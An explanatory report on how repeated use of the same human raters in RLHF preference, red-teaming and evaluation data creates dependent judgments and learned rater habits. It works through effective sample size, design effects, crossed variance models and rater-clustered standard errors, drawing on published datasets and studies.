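# Reusing the same human raters: dependence between judgments and learned rater behaviour in AI training and evaluation data

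## How a few people come to supply most of the judgments

Companies that build large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, pay people to judge what those models write. A person might read two answers to the same question and pick the better one, spend an hour trying to get a model to write something offensive, or score a finished model before release. These people are raters ("annotators" or "labelers" in much of the literature), and each recorded label, comparison, score or attack is a judgment.

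The same raters often do this work many times, which causes two problems. First, judgments from one person resemble each other, so ten thousand judgments from twenty people carry less information than ten thousand judgments from ten thousand people. This statistical problem is usually called non-independence, or dependence. Second, people change, so someone who has compared answers for three months may no longer judge as a newcomer would. Survey researchers, who have long interviewed the same people repeatedly, call this panel conditioning.

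### Where human judgments enter

Preference comparisons are the best-known use of rater judgments. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), into four steps. First, raters rank alternative outputs of a model by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where several raters ranked the same outputs, the developer combines their verdicts, for example by majority. Third, the developer trains a separate reward model to score any output by predicting what raters would prefer. Fourth, the developer adjusts the original model to produce higher-scoring outputs.

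In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), an account of early work at the AI company Anthropic, Bai, Jones and colleagues convert the difference Δ between the reward model's scores for two answers into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)), that a rater prefers the higher-scoring one. Equal scores mean 50%, and a difference of 1 means about 73%. The trained reward model scores a great many answers that no person ever reads, so a preference peculiar to a few raters can affect the scores of many answers they never saw.

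Developers have handed part of this labour to models. *Decoding Alignment* (Chalkidis, 2025) describes one method, in which the developer prompts a model to answer in line with stated objectives, then uses the contrast between those answers and unfiltered ones for training. But according to *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset from NVIDIA, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists to label data, directly or through vendors, even though they had access to the strongest models.

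Crowdworkers are also used for red-teaming, which means attacking a model to find out how it fails. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes Anthropic's version. A crowdworker chatted with an AI assistant and tried to make it behave badly. At every turn, the worker saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. At the end, the worker rated the attack from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful). One conversation produced an attack, one or more comparisons and a score, all from the same person. Anthropic used some of the comparisons to train a reward model for harmlessness.

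Raters also compare models with each other. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once, with both replying at every turn, and converted the win rates into Elo scores, which are also used to rate chess players. A model 100 Elo points ahead of another wins about 64% of their comparisons.

### Four ways of using a rater again

"Reuse" covers several practices that do different kinds of damage.

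The simplest form of reuse is one rater judging many items in a single round, which makes the judgments dependent. If someone who judges 600 items likes long answers, that preference tilts all 600 judgments the same way, and collecting another 600 from the same person doesn't cancel it. The rater may also tire or learn over a long sitting, which can add some conditioning, but the dependence is there from the second judgment on.

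When a rater returns for a later round, the new judgments reflect the same tastes as the old ones, so they are weaker confirmation than they appear. The rater has also read hundreds of answers by then, and may judge differently as a result. Bai and colleagues updated their models roughly weekly for about five weeks, and throughout the research they kept working with a list of crowdworkers chosen early on. They warned that the quality of their workers had probably improved during the project, which makes it harder to attribute the gains to the weekly updates. They also suspected that people who had done the task many times drifted towards more esoteric conversations.

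Raters also move between kinds of study. The larger worry here is conditioning, where earlier work changes how a rater judges later work. Anthropic often invited workers to switch from the red-teaming task to the helpfulness task because the harmful material could upset them. Someone who has spent a week provoking insults from a model may become more or less sensitive to harm in ordinary answers. Dependence is a problem when a reader treats two studies as independent confirmation of each other although the same people supplied the judgments for both.

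Finally, one rater may supply both training data and test data, which makes the two dependent. A reward model can learn that a particular rater likes bullet points and then do well on test items that the same rater judged, even if nobody's behaviour changes. The comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected to rank their models also went into their training data. Ganguli and colleagues trained their harmlessness model on choices the red team made while attacking one version of the assistant, then used it to score the red team's attacks on every version. At OpenAI, the contractors who supplied comparisons for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, also carried out the main evaluations, though the company checked the results with a separate group who had produced no training data.

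Dependence between judgments can occur without conditioning, the behaviour raters learn through practice, and conditioning can occur without dependence. Several judgments from one rater are dependent even if that rater's standards never change. Someone who gives only one judgment to a dataset adds no dependence of this sort, but may already have two years of practice from working for other clients. Hiring more people reduces dependence, but it reduces conditioning only if they are new to the work.

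### How unevenly the work falls

In the early datasets, the work was divided very unevenly. Ganguli and colleagues recruited 324 workers, who made 38,961 attacks, and about 50 of those workers made about 80% of the attacks. The prolific workers averaged about 620 attacks each, and the others fewer than 30. This is unsurprising given the terms of the job. Most of the workers came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online market for small tasks, where Anthropic paid between $7.50 and $9.50 for a set of five conversations, and anyone who finished one set could take another. Some workers saved time by reusing a template that asked for an insulting word that began with a given letter and described a given target. Ganguli and colleagues report that their main results hold when they control for the prolific workers.

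Anthropic's preference data came from an even narrower group. When Bai and colleagues were choosing which workers to keep, they found that roughly 20 people had produced about 80% of the data. They evaluated only those 20 or so, mostly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and used the results to draw up a list of "select" workers. The concentration therefore existed before the researchers selected anyone, and their selection built on it. The 80% figure describes the data at the time of selection. The final dataset of about 162,000 comparisons also includes work from people hired on the freelance site Upwork, so the work may be distributed differently.

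OpenAI deliberately kept its InstructGPT labeling team small, hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI to write example answers and compare answers.

Public datasets now range from a couple of hundred raters to several thousand. MultiPref, a preference dataset from 2024, is among the smaller ones. According to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses it to train reward models, MultiPref has 227 raters and four judgments per comparison, two from people with a graduate degree in the relevant field and two from ordinary crowdworkers. *ResponseRank* drops overlong texts, and the 9,846 comparisons that remain work out to more than 170 judgments per person on average. When *ResponseRank* needs a smaller training set, it selects raters and keeps all their comparisons instead of selecting comparisons at random, on the grounds that a dataset with only one or two comparisons per rater would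 be unrealistic. This suggests that people in the field regard it as normal for each rater to supply many judgments.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces the Community Alignment dataset, which has 3,603 raters in five countries. The median rater completed 26 conversations, or 67 comparisons, but some completed many more, up to 249 conversations. *PrivacyAlign* (2026), on how AI agents handle personal information, draws on 599 raters from more than 20 countries. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), workers from Prolific, a platform for research participants, gave 31,250 ratings of open-ended answers. They could return for several sessions, so the number of ratings is a poor guide to the number of people.

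*HelpSteer3-Preference* has the widest pool of raters among these datasets, with more than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions judging 40,476 items. Wang and colleagues collected three to five judgments per item and kept the three that agreed best, or about 19 per person. Such an average can mislead. In the 2022 red-team data, the average was 120 attacks per worker, far fewer than the prolific workers made and far more than most of the others did. Measuring the actual spread requires rater identifiers, which show who made each judgment. Anthropic's red-team data includes them as arbitrary numbers from 0 to 318. *RE-PO* (2025) notes that MultiPref also has identifiers, and uses them to estimate how reliable each rater is.

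### How far different clients share the same workers

Psychologists had a related problem when they moved many of their experiments to Mechanical Turk. Across 132 academic studies on the platform, 7,498 workers completed 16,408 tasks, and the most active tenth of workers did 41% of the tasks. A researcher running a follow-up experiment could easily test the same people twice.

Stewart, Ungemach and colleagues (2015), in *The average laboratory samples a population of 7,300 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers*, set out to measure how many workers a laboratory can reach at all. They borrowed capture-recapture, a method from ecology. To count the fish in a lake, catch some, mark them and put them back; then fish again and see what share of the new catch carries a mark. With n₁ fish in one catch, n₂ in the other and m in both, the estimate for the lake is

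N = n₁ × n₂ / m.

On Mechanical Turk, the worker's account number serves as the mark. For example, two large surveys ran at the same time in the spring of 2015. One reached 9,950 workers, the other reached 3,014, and 1,839 workers took both, so N is 9,950 × 3,014 / 1,839, or about 16,300.

For their main estimate, Stewart and colleagues pooled records from seven laboratories in the United States, Europe and Australia, covering 114,460 sessions by 33,408 people between January 2012 and March 2015. They used a version of the method that allows for workers joining and leaving over that period. The average laboratory was drawing on about 7,300 workers in any quarter. About 74% of workers stayed from one quarter to the next, so half the pool was replaced in about seven months. Of all the workers, 36% had worked for more than one of the seven laboratories, and the true overlap must be larger because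 hundreds of other research groups also used the site. Posting larger batches enlarged the pool but paying more did not, which fits the idea that the most active workers get to new tasks first and crowd out the rest.

Mechanical Turk had far more workers than the 7,300 that one laboratory could reach in three months with the usual practices of the time. In *Tapped out or barely tapped*, Robinson, Rosenzweig and colleagues (2019) directly counted at least 250,810 workers who had completed a task through TurkPrime, a service that researchers use to run studies on the site. Between 80,000 and 85,000 American workers were active each year, and more than half of them were new.

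In the same records, however, the most active 5.7% of workers completed 42.2% of the tasks, while the 72.4% with the least experience completed 12.3%. Robinson and colleagues attribute this mostly to researchers' own filters. Studies commonly admit only workers with a 95% approval rate and at least 100 completed tasks, and the task requirement alone excludes about 35% of the workforce. The filters cannot fully explain the imbalance, because Robinson and colleagues expected that even a study open to everyone would fill up with experienced workers, who spend more time on the site and may have tools for catching desirable tasks. A client who wants newcomers probably has to reserve places for them.

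All of this evidence comes from one platform and mostly from academic research, before the boom in chatbot training. Still, it shows that a platform can have many registered workers but few active ones.

### Why developers keep the raters they have

A project spends money on finding and preparing a good rater before it gets any usable judgments, and it loses that investment when the rater leaves. For HelpSteer, an earlier dataset in the NVIDIA series, candidates took a training course and did trial assignments, and only those who passed could join. *Human-Centered Data Collection for Machine Learning*, a short course taught by survey and data-quality specialists (Eckman, Gordon and Kreuter, 2026), similarly recommends that raters pass a "gold set", a batch of items with known answers, before they start, and that the project monitor agreement as the work proceeds.

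Some raters are also hard to replace. *HelpSteer3-Preference* required raters to have a relevant degree for science questions and work experience in software engineering for code. Eckman and colleagues describe domain experts as high-quality, expensive and scarce.

A team that updates its models every week also needs raters who can start quickly and without instruction. Bai and colleagues found it easier to get very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where they could pay by the hour, but Mechanical Turk workers produced data much faster and supplied about 80% of the data. Regular contact with workers also helps. Anthropic invited its select workers to a Slack channel where they could report problems, and it raised their pay when some of them mentioned that certain models replied slowly. Ganguli and colleagues deliberately kept to a group of Upwork freelancers for reviewing harmful transcripts,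 because people who moderate such material had advised them that a sense of community protects workers from its effects.

Of the reasons for relying on a few raters, consistency affects the data most directly. A developer who wants raters to apply the company's own standards will prefer those who already do. Coyne cites OpenAI's practice for InstructGPT, where agreement with the researchers below 75% counted against a candidate. Wang and colleagues credit the high agreement in their data partly to recruiting strictly and removing weak performers, and partly to later deleting outlying judgments. High agreement is useful, but selecting raters this way also produces a pool of people who resemble each other, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among raters who weren't selected this way.

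Treating workers fairly can also narrow the pool of raters. The vendor Translated, which supplied the multilingual raters for *HelpSteer3-Preference*, restricts new sign-ups so that its existing workers do not compete too hard for jobs.

### Vendors, and what outsiders cannot see

Developers get much of this labour through intermediaries. Eckman and colleagues, one of whom works for Prolific, describe the market as of May 2026. Scale AI concentrates on RLHF and on complex data that mixes text with other media. Labelbox combines labelling software with a workforce, Prolific offers pools meant to be representative, and Amazon's labelling service relies on Mechanical Turk. They also list Surge AI as a source of crowdworkers.

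A vendor may influence how its raters judge. In *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Scale AI managed the raters for general, science and coding questions, and those raters tended to call one answer clearly better than the other. Translated's raters, who judged the multilingual questions, more often gave verdicts close to a tie. Wang and colleagues suspect that Scale AI trains its raters, explicitly or implicitly, to state clear preferences. They also allow that the multilingual questions may have been easier, so that the answers differed less in quality. If the training explanation is right, two raters who have never met can still give dependent judgments because the same vendor trained them.

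The number of raters that the big developers share is not public. Chalkidis reviewed the published documentation of six model families from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Alibaba and found that most of them explain what raters are asked to do, but that details of how the companies select and train raters are limited. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025), citing that survey, says that developers of major models virtually stopped reporting on raters' backgrounds or training after 2022.

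Some raters may have worked for more than one AI company, but the available records don't prove that any did. Scale AI supplied raters for OpenAI's InstructGPT and later for NVIDIA, and OpenAI and Anthropic were both hiring on Upwork around 2022. The method that Stewart and colleagues used could measure the overlap, but it needs an identifier that stays with a worker across clients, as Amazon's account numbers did across the seven laboratories. Anthropic's red-team data identifies workers by arbitrary numbers, which protects their privacy but also prevents matching them to workers in other companies' data. A vendor that serves several AI companies could count the overlap from its own payment records.

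## Effective sample size when one rater gives many judgments

The effective sample size of Anthropic's red-team data, which contains 38,961 attacks, depends on how unevenly people shared the work and how similar each person's judgments are to one another. Statisticians measure this similarity with the intraclass correlation, ρ (rho).

### From correlation to sample size

Suppose that raters score answers from 0 to 100 and a developer wants to know the average score. Each judgment has three parts:

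judgment = overall average + rater's offset + remainder.

The offset is a rater's personal habit. Someone with an offset of +8 scores answers 8 points above the average in the long run. The remainder covers everything else, such as the quality of the particular answer and the rater's mood. Let B be the variance of the offsets between raters, and W the variance of the remainders within one rater's judgments. The intraclass correlation is the share of the total variance that lies between raters:

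ρ = B / (B + W).

ρ is the correlation between two judgments picked at random from the same rater. At ρ = 0, knowing who gave a judgment doesn't help predict it. At ρ = 1, all of a rater's judgments are identical, so a second one adds no information.

Now let R raters give m judgments each. A rater's offset goes into all m of that rater's judgments, so it averages out only across raters. The remainders average out across all Rm judgments. The variance of the overall average is therefore

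B/R + W/(Rm).

If Rm different people had given one judgment each, the variance would have been (B + W)/(Rm). Dividing the first expression by the second gives the design effect, the factor by which clustering multiplies the variance:

design effect = (mB + W) / (B + W) = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the actual number of judgments divided by the design effect, or Rm / (1 + (m − 1)ρ).

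Even a small correlation can greatly increase the standard error, which sets the width of a confidence interval, because its effect in the formula grows with the number of judgments per rater. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a paper on medical trials that assign whole groups of patients to a treatment, gives figures for ρ = 0.01. The standard error grows by only 4% with 10 observations per group, but by 41% with 100, and it more than triples with 1,000.

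As m increases, the effective sample size rises towards a ceiling of R/ρ. Each rater therefore contributes the equivalent of at most 1/ρ independent judgments, however many they make. This limit is 100 at ρ = 0.01, 20 at ρ = 0.05 and 5 at ρ = 0.2. At ρ = 1, the ceiling R/ρ equals the number of raters. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* makes the same point about patients: if everyone in a medical practice were identical, measuring more than one of them would have no advantage.

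Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, calculates how many judgments a study needs to show that people prefer one model to another. If the better model wins 56% of the time, a study needs about 731 judgments for a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Lee treats the judgments as independent and describes the result as a best case. At ρ = 0.05, 20 raters could never supply the equivalent of 731 independent judgments, because their effective sample size cannot exceed 400, however many judgments they give. Fifty raters could reach 731 with about 2,600 judgments in total, and 100 raters with about 1,100.

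### Unequal workloads

The formula so far assumes that everyone does the same amount of work. When workloads differ, a prolific rater's offset counts for more in the average. Repeating the derivation with a separate m for each rater gives the same design effect, except that Σm²/Σm replaces m, where Σ means a sum over all raters:

design effect = 1 + (Σm²/Σm − 1)ρ.

If m is the number of judgments each rater gives, Σm²/Σm is the average workload of the rater behind a randomly chosen judgment. Suppose one rater gives 90 judgments and another gives 10. The average workload per rater is 50, but 90 of the 100 judgments came from the busier rater, so Σm²/Σm is higher, at (8,100 + 100)/100 = 82.

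The effective number of raters is (Σm)²/Σm², the number of equally busy raters who would produce the same design effect. Here it is 10,000/8,200, or about 1.2. When workloads are equal, it is R, the actual number of raters. The effective sample size cannot exceed the effective number of raters divided by ρ.

Ganguli and colleagues report enough about their red team for a rough estimate of the effective number of raters. If 50 of the 324 workers made exactly 80% of the 38,961 attacks and shared them evenly, each made about 623. If the other 274 shared the rest evenly, each made about 28. Then, with m as the number of attacks each worker made, Σm² is about 19.65 million, Σm²/Σm is about 504, and the effective number of raters is about 77.

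Treat each attack as one judgment, namely the attacker's own score for how well it worked. The effective sample size then depends on ρ:

| Assumed ρ | Effective judgments if all 324 workers had done equal work | Effective judgments if 50 workers did 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38,961 | 38,961 |
| 0.01 | about 17,770 | about 6,460 |
| 0.05 | about 5,600 | about 1,490 |

The even split and both positive values of ρ are assumptions. Any unevenness among the 50 busiest workers, or among the other 274, would raise Σm² and lower the effective number of raters below 77. Ganguli and colleagues estimated each worker's skill with a statistical model and found that some were particularly effective attackers and others were not. This suggests that ρ is above zero, but they measured skill by a reward model's scores, not by the workers' own ratings.

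The workers rated about 35% of their attacks as successful. If all the ratings were independent, the 95% confidence interval would be about ±0.5 percentage points. It widens to about ±1.2 points at ρ = 0.01 and ±2.4 points at ρ = 0.05. The dataset is still large enough to estimate an overall success rate, but comparisons between subgroups, such as one kind of attack on one model, have much less margin for lost precision.

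Putting the average group size into the formula is a common shortcut, but it overstates the effective sample size on data like these. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* recommends using the average if group sizes vary little, or the largest size to be cautious. For the red team at ρ = 0.01, the average workload of 120 gives 17,770 effective judgments, nearly three times the correct number. The largest workload, 623, gives about 5,400, which is closer and is an underestimate rather than an overestimate.

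### When items vary as well

Chance variation comes from the items as well as the raters. A study uses a particular set of items, such as questions put to a model, and another set might have been easier. A crossed model allows for both sources. In the simplest crossed design, each of R raters judges each of I items, and statisticians split the variance of a judgment into four components. Each component shrinks at its own rate when the study averages over more raters, items or repeats.

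| Component | What it covers | Number that divides it | What shrinks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater | One rater is lenient about everything | R | More raters |
| Item | One question draws poor answers | I | More items |
| Rater × item | One rater dislikes a particular joke that others enjoy | R × I | More raters or more items |
| Residual | The same rater scores the same answer differently on another day | R × I × repeats | More raters, items or repeats |

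The variance of the overall average is the sum of the rater, item, interaction and residual components, each divided by the number of times it is sampled. Adding items to a study with ten raters reduces every part of the error except the rater component, which stays at one tenth of its original size. Adding raters who all judge the same 100 items leaves the item component at one hundredth of its original size. In the earlier model, where each rater judges a separate set of items, the remainder W combines the item, interaction and residual components.

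This method of dividing up error belongs to generalizability theory, a branch of educational and psychological measurement. *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) applies it to AI raters, varying the model, prompt template and format. That study has only one score for each combination of conditions, so it cannot separate the last interaction from the residual. The same is true of any human study in which each rater sees each item once.

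The residual can be large. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM, a public dataset in which 1,500 people from 75 countries talked to language models and scored the replies from 0 to 100. It identifies 683 pairs of nearly identical exchanges, each pair scored by the same person. In 136 pairs, about 20%, the two scores differed by at least 15 points. One person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Averaging repeated scores from one person would reduce this kind of error, but not a lasting tendency to score high or low.

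Differences between the items being rated can account for less of the variance in scores than one might expect. In *Can Third-Party Annotators Reliably Evaluate Conversational Recommender Systems?*, Müller, Barroso Gstrein and colleagues (2026) fitted a crossed model to 1,053 evaluations of 200 conversations about films. Crowdworkers answered 18 questions about each conversation. Differences between conversations accounted for 30% of the variance in scores for accuracy and satisfaction, but only 12% of the variance in scores for how human the recommender seemed. The rest was residual variance and differences between raters. Averaging scores from about five raters per conversation raised the conversations' share to 69% for accuracy and 41% for humanness.

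### Comparing two models

Reusing a rater can help when developers want to know whether one model beats another, which they often care about more than a model's average score. If a lenient rater adds 8 points to every score, the 8 points cancel when the developer subtracts that rater's score for model B from their score for model A. If different people score the two models, model A may look better only because its raters were more lenient.

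*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) distinguishes two ways to have each rater score every system. A study can give each rater one output from every system, which controls for the rater's general leniency. Or it can give each rater every system's output for the same input, which also controls for the fact that some raters are strict only about certain material, such as the style of legal documents. If one system's legal documents went to such a rater and another's went to someone else, the comparison would be unfair even though both raters had scored both systems.

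Neither arrangement removes a rater's preference for one of the models. Suppose model A writes long answers, model B writes short ones, and a rater likes long answers. The rater's scores will favour A on item after item, and subtracting B's score from A's does not remove that preference. The variance of these preferences across raters now plays the role that the variance of offsets played before. Dividing it by the number of raters gives an error variance that more items cannot reduce.

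*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) includes estimates of rating variation from several large human evaluations of older text generators, converted to a scale from 0 to 1. In its "high variance" setting, which is typical of most of the datasets, the standard deviation is only 0.01 for raters' general leniency but 0.11 for their preference for one model over another. It is 0.14 for differences in how well an item suits each model, and 0.26 for the residual.

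Putting those values into the crossed model gives the standard error of the difference between two models, if each rater scores both models on every item:

| Raters | Items | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.068 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.064 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.039 |

With three raters, increasing the number of items from 100 to 1,000 barely helps. Having ten raters judge the original 100 items works much better and takes a third as many judgments. The design in the first row was the most common among the papers surveyed from a 2019 language-processing conference, and in simulations it could reliably detect only differences of about 0.2 or more.

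Pairwise preference data have no leniency to remove, because the rater picks an answer instead of scoring each one. Raters still differ in taste, and the effect of taste on ρ depends on what the developer wants to estimate. For example, a rater might always pick the longer answer. If the developer is estimating how often model A beats model B, and the two write equally long answers on average, this habit favours neither model consistently and adds little to ρ. But the rater's judgments are almost perfectly correlated if the developer is estimating how often people prefer the longer answer.

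The effective sample size formula applies to an average, but a reward model learns many things from the same comparisons, including how people feel about length, tone and refusals, so no single effective sample size covers them all. The ceiling is still a useful warning for any one of them, because a reward model may be trained on 100,000 examples of a preference for long answers that reflect the tastes of only 77 people.

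### Which people the claim is about

The rater component counts as error only if the developer wants to generalise beyond the raters who took part. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats test questions in a similar way, as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population, and its error bars describe how much the result might have differed with another draw. Applying the same reasoning to raters means treating the people in the study as a random draw from everyone who might have judged.

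A hospital may want an assistant to suit only its own twelve triage nurses. If all twelve take part, their offsets and tastes are what the hospital wants to measure, so the rater component no longer contributes to the error. The item and residual components still do, because the nurses have seen only some of the answers the assistant will give and may contradict themselves. But if the hospital wants to know whether next year's nurses will like the assistant, the rater component contributes to the error again.

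The same data can provide thousands of observations for a claim about particular raters but only a handful for a claim about raters in general. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using AI to mark language learners' writing, uses artificial data in which three models produce 7,200 scores for 120 learners. All 7,200 scores are evidence about how those three models mark. For a claim about language models in general, the sample is only three models, and running each of them more often would not enlarge it.

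A company that sells a chatbot to the public is making the general kind of claim. It could decide that its raters' job is to apply a written policy, and so treat their personal tastes as errors. Clustering by rater would still matter, because the company would want another set of trained raters to reach the same result.

### Low agreement, bias and poor sampling

Raters can disagree about an item even when there is no dependence between each rater's own judgments. Agreement would be poor if everyone scored at random, which would make ρ zero, but also if every rater were perfectly consistent and some were much stricter than others, which would make ρ high. The agreement figures from Ganguli and colleagues therefore can't be used as ρ in the design effect. When they had three reviewers re-score 1,000 attacks, agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was only 0.32 on Fleiss's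 kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the five-point scores to success or failure.

The term "intraclass correlation" adds to the confusion because it is used for two different quantities. Studies of agreement often report one that treats the item as the cluster, so a high value means that raters agree about which items are good. In the design effect, the rater is the cluster, so a high value means that each rater's judgments resemble one another. Müller and colleagues report an item-based intraclass correlation of zero for 17 of their 18 questions and explain the zeros by differences in strictness between raters. That explanation is doubtful, because their crossed model also includes strictness in the total variance yet attributes 12% to 30% of the total to the conversations. With conversations assigned to raters at random, the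 two models should give similar results, so the zeros may come from a problem in fitting the simpler one.

Bias is an error in a consistent direction, and a larger effective sample size does not reduce it. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, illustrate this with raters whose working conditions shift their preferences. If 20% of judgments come from raters under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose a comforting answer, the overall rate of choosing such answers rises by 3 points, whether the correlation ρ is 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Correlation makes the estimated rate less precise, so the shift is harder to detect.

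Whether a sample is representative depends on who the raters are. If ten thousand American graduates each give one judgment, the data have no clustering by rater, but the result may be a precise estimate of the wrong population's views. About two thirds of the 115 red-team workers who answered a demographic survey had at least a college degree, compared with about a third of the US population. Hiring more workers through the same channels would have raised the effective sample size without changing that proportion.

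Balancing a pool by demographic group doesn't remove dependence either. *PEBS* (Raj, 2026) estimated personal scoring habits for 1,394 of the PRISM raters and tested whether age, gender, region, education, politics or fluency in English explained them. Only gender had a statistically reliable link with these habits, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Two raters of the same age, sex and education can have quite different habits, and each will repeat them from one judgment to the next.

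### What is known about the size of ρ

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state in a July 2026 paper, revised that September, that nobody has directly measured the intraclass correlation among RLHF raters. They are mainly concerned with a further layer of clustering, in which raters resemble each other because they share working conditions, but they make no exception for repeated judgments from one person. No direct estimate from a company's preference data appears to have been published since. In other fields, most intraclass correlations lie between 0 and 0.20, though the range is very wide, according to *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research*. For the red team's workload, a correlation of 0 would give 38,961 effective judgments, and 0.20 would give fewer than 400.

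The nearest public figures come from Raj's analysis of PRISM. The raters' offsets have a variance of 115.7 squared points on the 0–100 scale, and the residual standard deviation is 23.5 points, a variance of about 552. If the residual excludes the offsets, ρ is 115.7/(115.7 + 552), or about 0.17. If it includes them, ρ is 115.7/552, or about 0.21. Raj describes the residual as what remains after fitting one scoring rule to everybody, so the higher figure is more likely. Either way, a PRISM rater's scores would be worth at most five or six independent judgments for estimating an average score.

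That does not make 0.2 a sensible default for preference data. An offset shifts a rater's scores for both answers equally, so it cannot change which one the rater prefers. Raj proves that correcting each rater's offset and scale leaves a reward model's ranking of any set of answers unchanged, provided that higher rewards still translate into higher scores. Comparisons are affected by variation in raters' taste, which the offset variance does not measure.

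Raj's own forecasts also failed on preference data. They used a formula based on the variance between raters or other groups to predict how much a personal correction would reduce prediction error. On four datasets of numerical ratings, the predictions were within 0.2 percentage points of the actual reduction. On MultiPref, whose raters compare two answers on a five-point scale, the formula predicted a reduction of 18%, but the actual reduction was 0.5%. Raj attributes the failure to the formula's assumption that ratings are normally distributed, which MultiPref's preference labels violate.

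## Analysing data in which raters repeat

If a dataset records who made each judgment, an analyst can estimate from the data how strongly judgments depend on the rater, and so can correct for ρ without knowing it in advance. The usual corrections are standard errors clustered by rater, mixed models, and bootstraps that resample whole raters. All of them work badly when there are few raters.

### Standard errors clustered by rater

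To cluster by rater, first subtract the overall average from every judgment. Then add up the differences for each rater separately. If D is one rater's total and n is the number of judgments, the standard error of the average is

√(ΣD²) / n.

D stays small if a rater's judgments vary randomly around the average, because the differences mostly cancel, but the differences add up if the rater is consistently above or below the average.

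Suppose four raters each compare models A and B five times, and they pick A five, four, two and one times. A wins 12 of the 20 comparisons, or 60%. Treating the comparisons as independent gives a standard error of 11 percentage points. Clustering by rater instead uses each rater's deviation from the average of three picks for A. These deviations are +2, +1, −1 and −2, their squares add up to 10, and the standard error is √10/20, or 16 points. Software usually multiplies the variance by R/(R − 1), where R is the number of raters, which raises the standard error to 18 points. To allow for having only four raters, it also multiplies the standard error by 3.18 instead of 1.96 when calculating the 95% interval. The interval grows from ±21 points to ±58 points, so these four raters tell us almost nothing about what other raters would prefer.

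Miller recommends the same formula for AI tests that contain groups of related questions. Clustering by passage tripled the standard error on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, but increased it by only about 10% on RACE-H, another reading test. In *Social Bias or Social Desirability?*, Weeber, Hinz and colleagues (2026) use the formula to cluster standard errors by respondent. About 500 respondents per task each rated eight descriptions of, for example, job applicants.

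Clustering by rater allows one person's judgments to depend on each other in any way, according to *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022). But judgments in different clusters must be independent, and the analyst must know which cluster each judgment belongs to. If a vendor has trained all its raters to prefer the same things, clustering by rater misses the dependence between them.

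The method also needs many clusters of roughly similar size, and there is no safe minimum. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, 20 clusters can be enough in very favourable cases, but 200 can be too few in unfavourable ones. They cite a simulation with 201 clusters, one of which held half the data, where tests meant to have a 5% false positive rate had a rate of nearly 50%. Adding raters who do very little work doesn't help, because a dataset with five prolific raters and fifteen occasional ones behaves as if it had five. Standard errors can also be far too small when very few raters receive the treatment under study. If a company tries new instructions on only one rater, the standard error for their effect can easily be too small by a factor of five.

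The jackknife is a safer version. The analyst leaves out one rater at a time, recalculates the result, and estimates the standard error from how much the result changes. In the example with four raters, this also gives 18 points. The two methods differ when workloads are uneven. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) found in simulations that jackknife methods are much more reliable when clusters are very unequal.

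To account for dependence within items as well as raters, the analyst adds the variance clustered by rater to the variance clustered by item, then subtracts the variance clustered by rater–item pair because both include it. This assumes that judgments sharing neither a rater nor an item are independent. Clustering by the pair alone would be a mistake because, if each rater sees each item once, every judgment becomes its own cluster and the clustering has no effect.

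### Mixed models

A mixed model adds an item effect to the earlier breakdown of a judgment:

judgment = overall average + rater effect + item effect + residual.

The software treats the rater effects and item effects as random draws from two separate normal distributions. It estimates the overall average and the variance of each distribution, then uses those variances to calculate the standard error. To compare two AI models, the analyst adds a term for which model wrote the answer.

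The crossed mixed model that Müller and colleagues fitted to their film conversations estimated the variance between raters, but they published only the conversations' share of the total variance, which was 30% for accuracy. The other 70% combines rater and residual variance. The 117 submissions they kept each covered nine of the conversations under study. If half of the 70% came from raters, ρ would be 0.35, and nine judgments from one person would be worth about 2.4 independent ones. If all of it were residual, the nine would count as nine independent judgments. Anyone planning a similar study would need to know which is closer to the truth, so researchers who fit such models should publish the rater variance.

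Mixed models can also handle incomplete data. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, randomly deleting 3% of the ratings from artificial data changed no variance component by more than 0.001.

A drawback of a model with a single effect per rater is its stronger assumption that any two judgments from the same person are equally correlated. MacKinnon and colleagues call this kind of model "almost certainly too simple". It doesn't fit a rater who is strict only about medical answers, or one who becomes stricter over a month. In a comparison of two AI models, it also doesn't account for raters who consistently favour one of them, so the analyst has to let the difference between the AI models vary from rater to rater.

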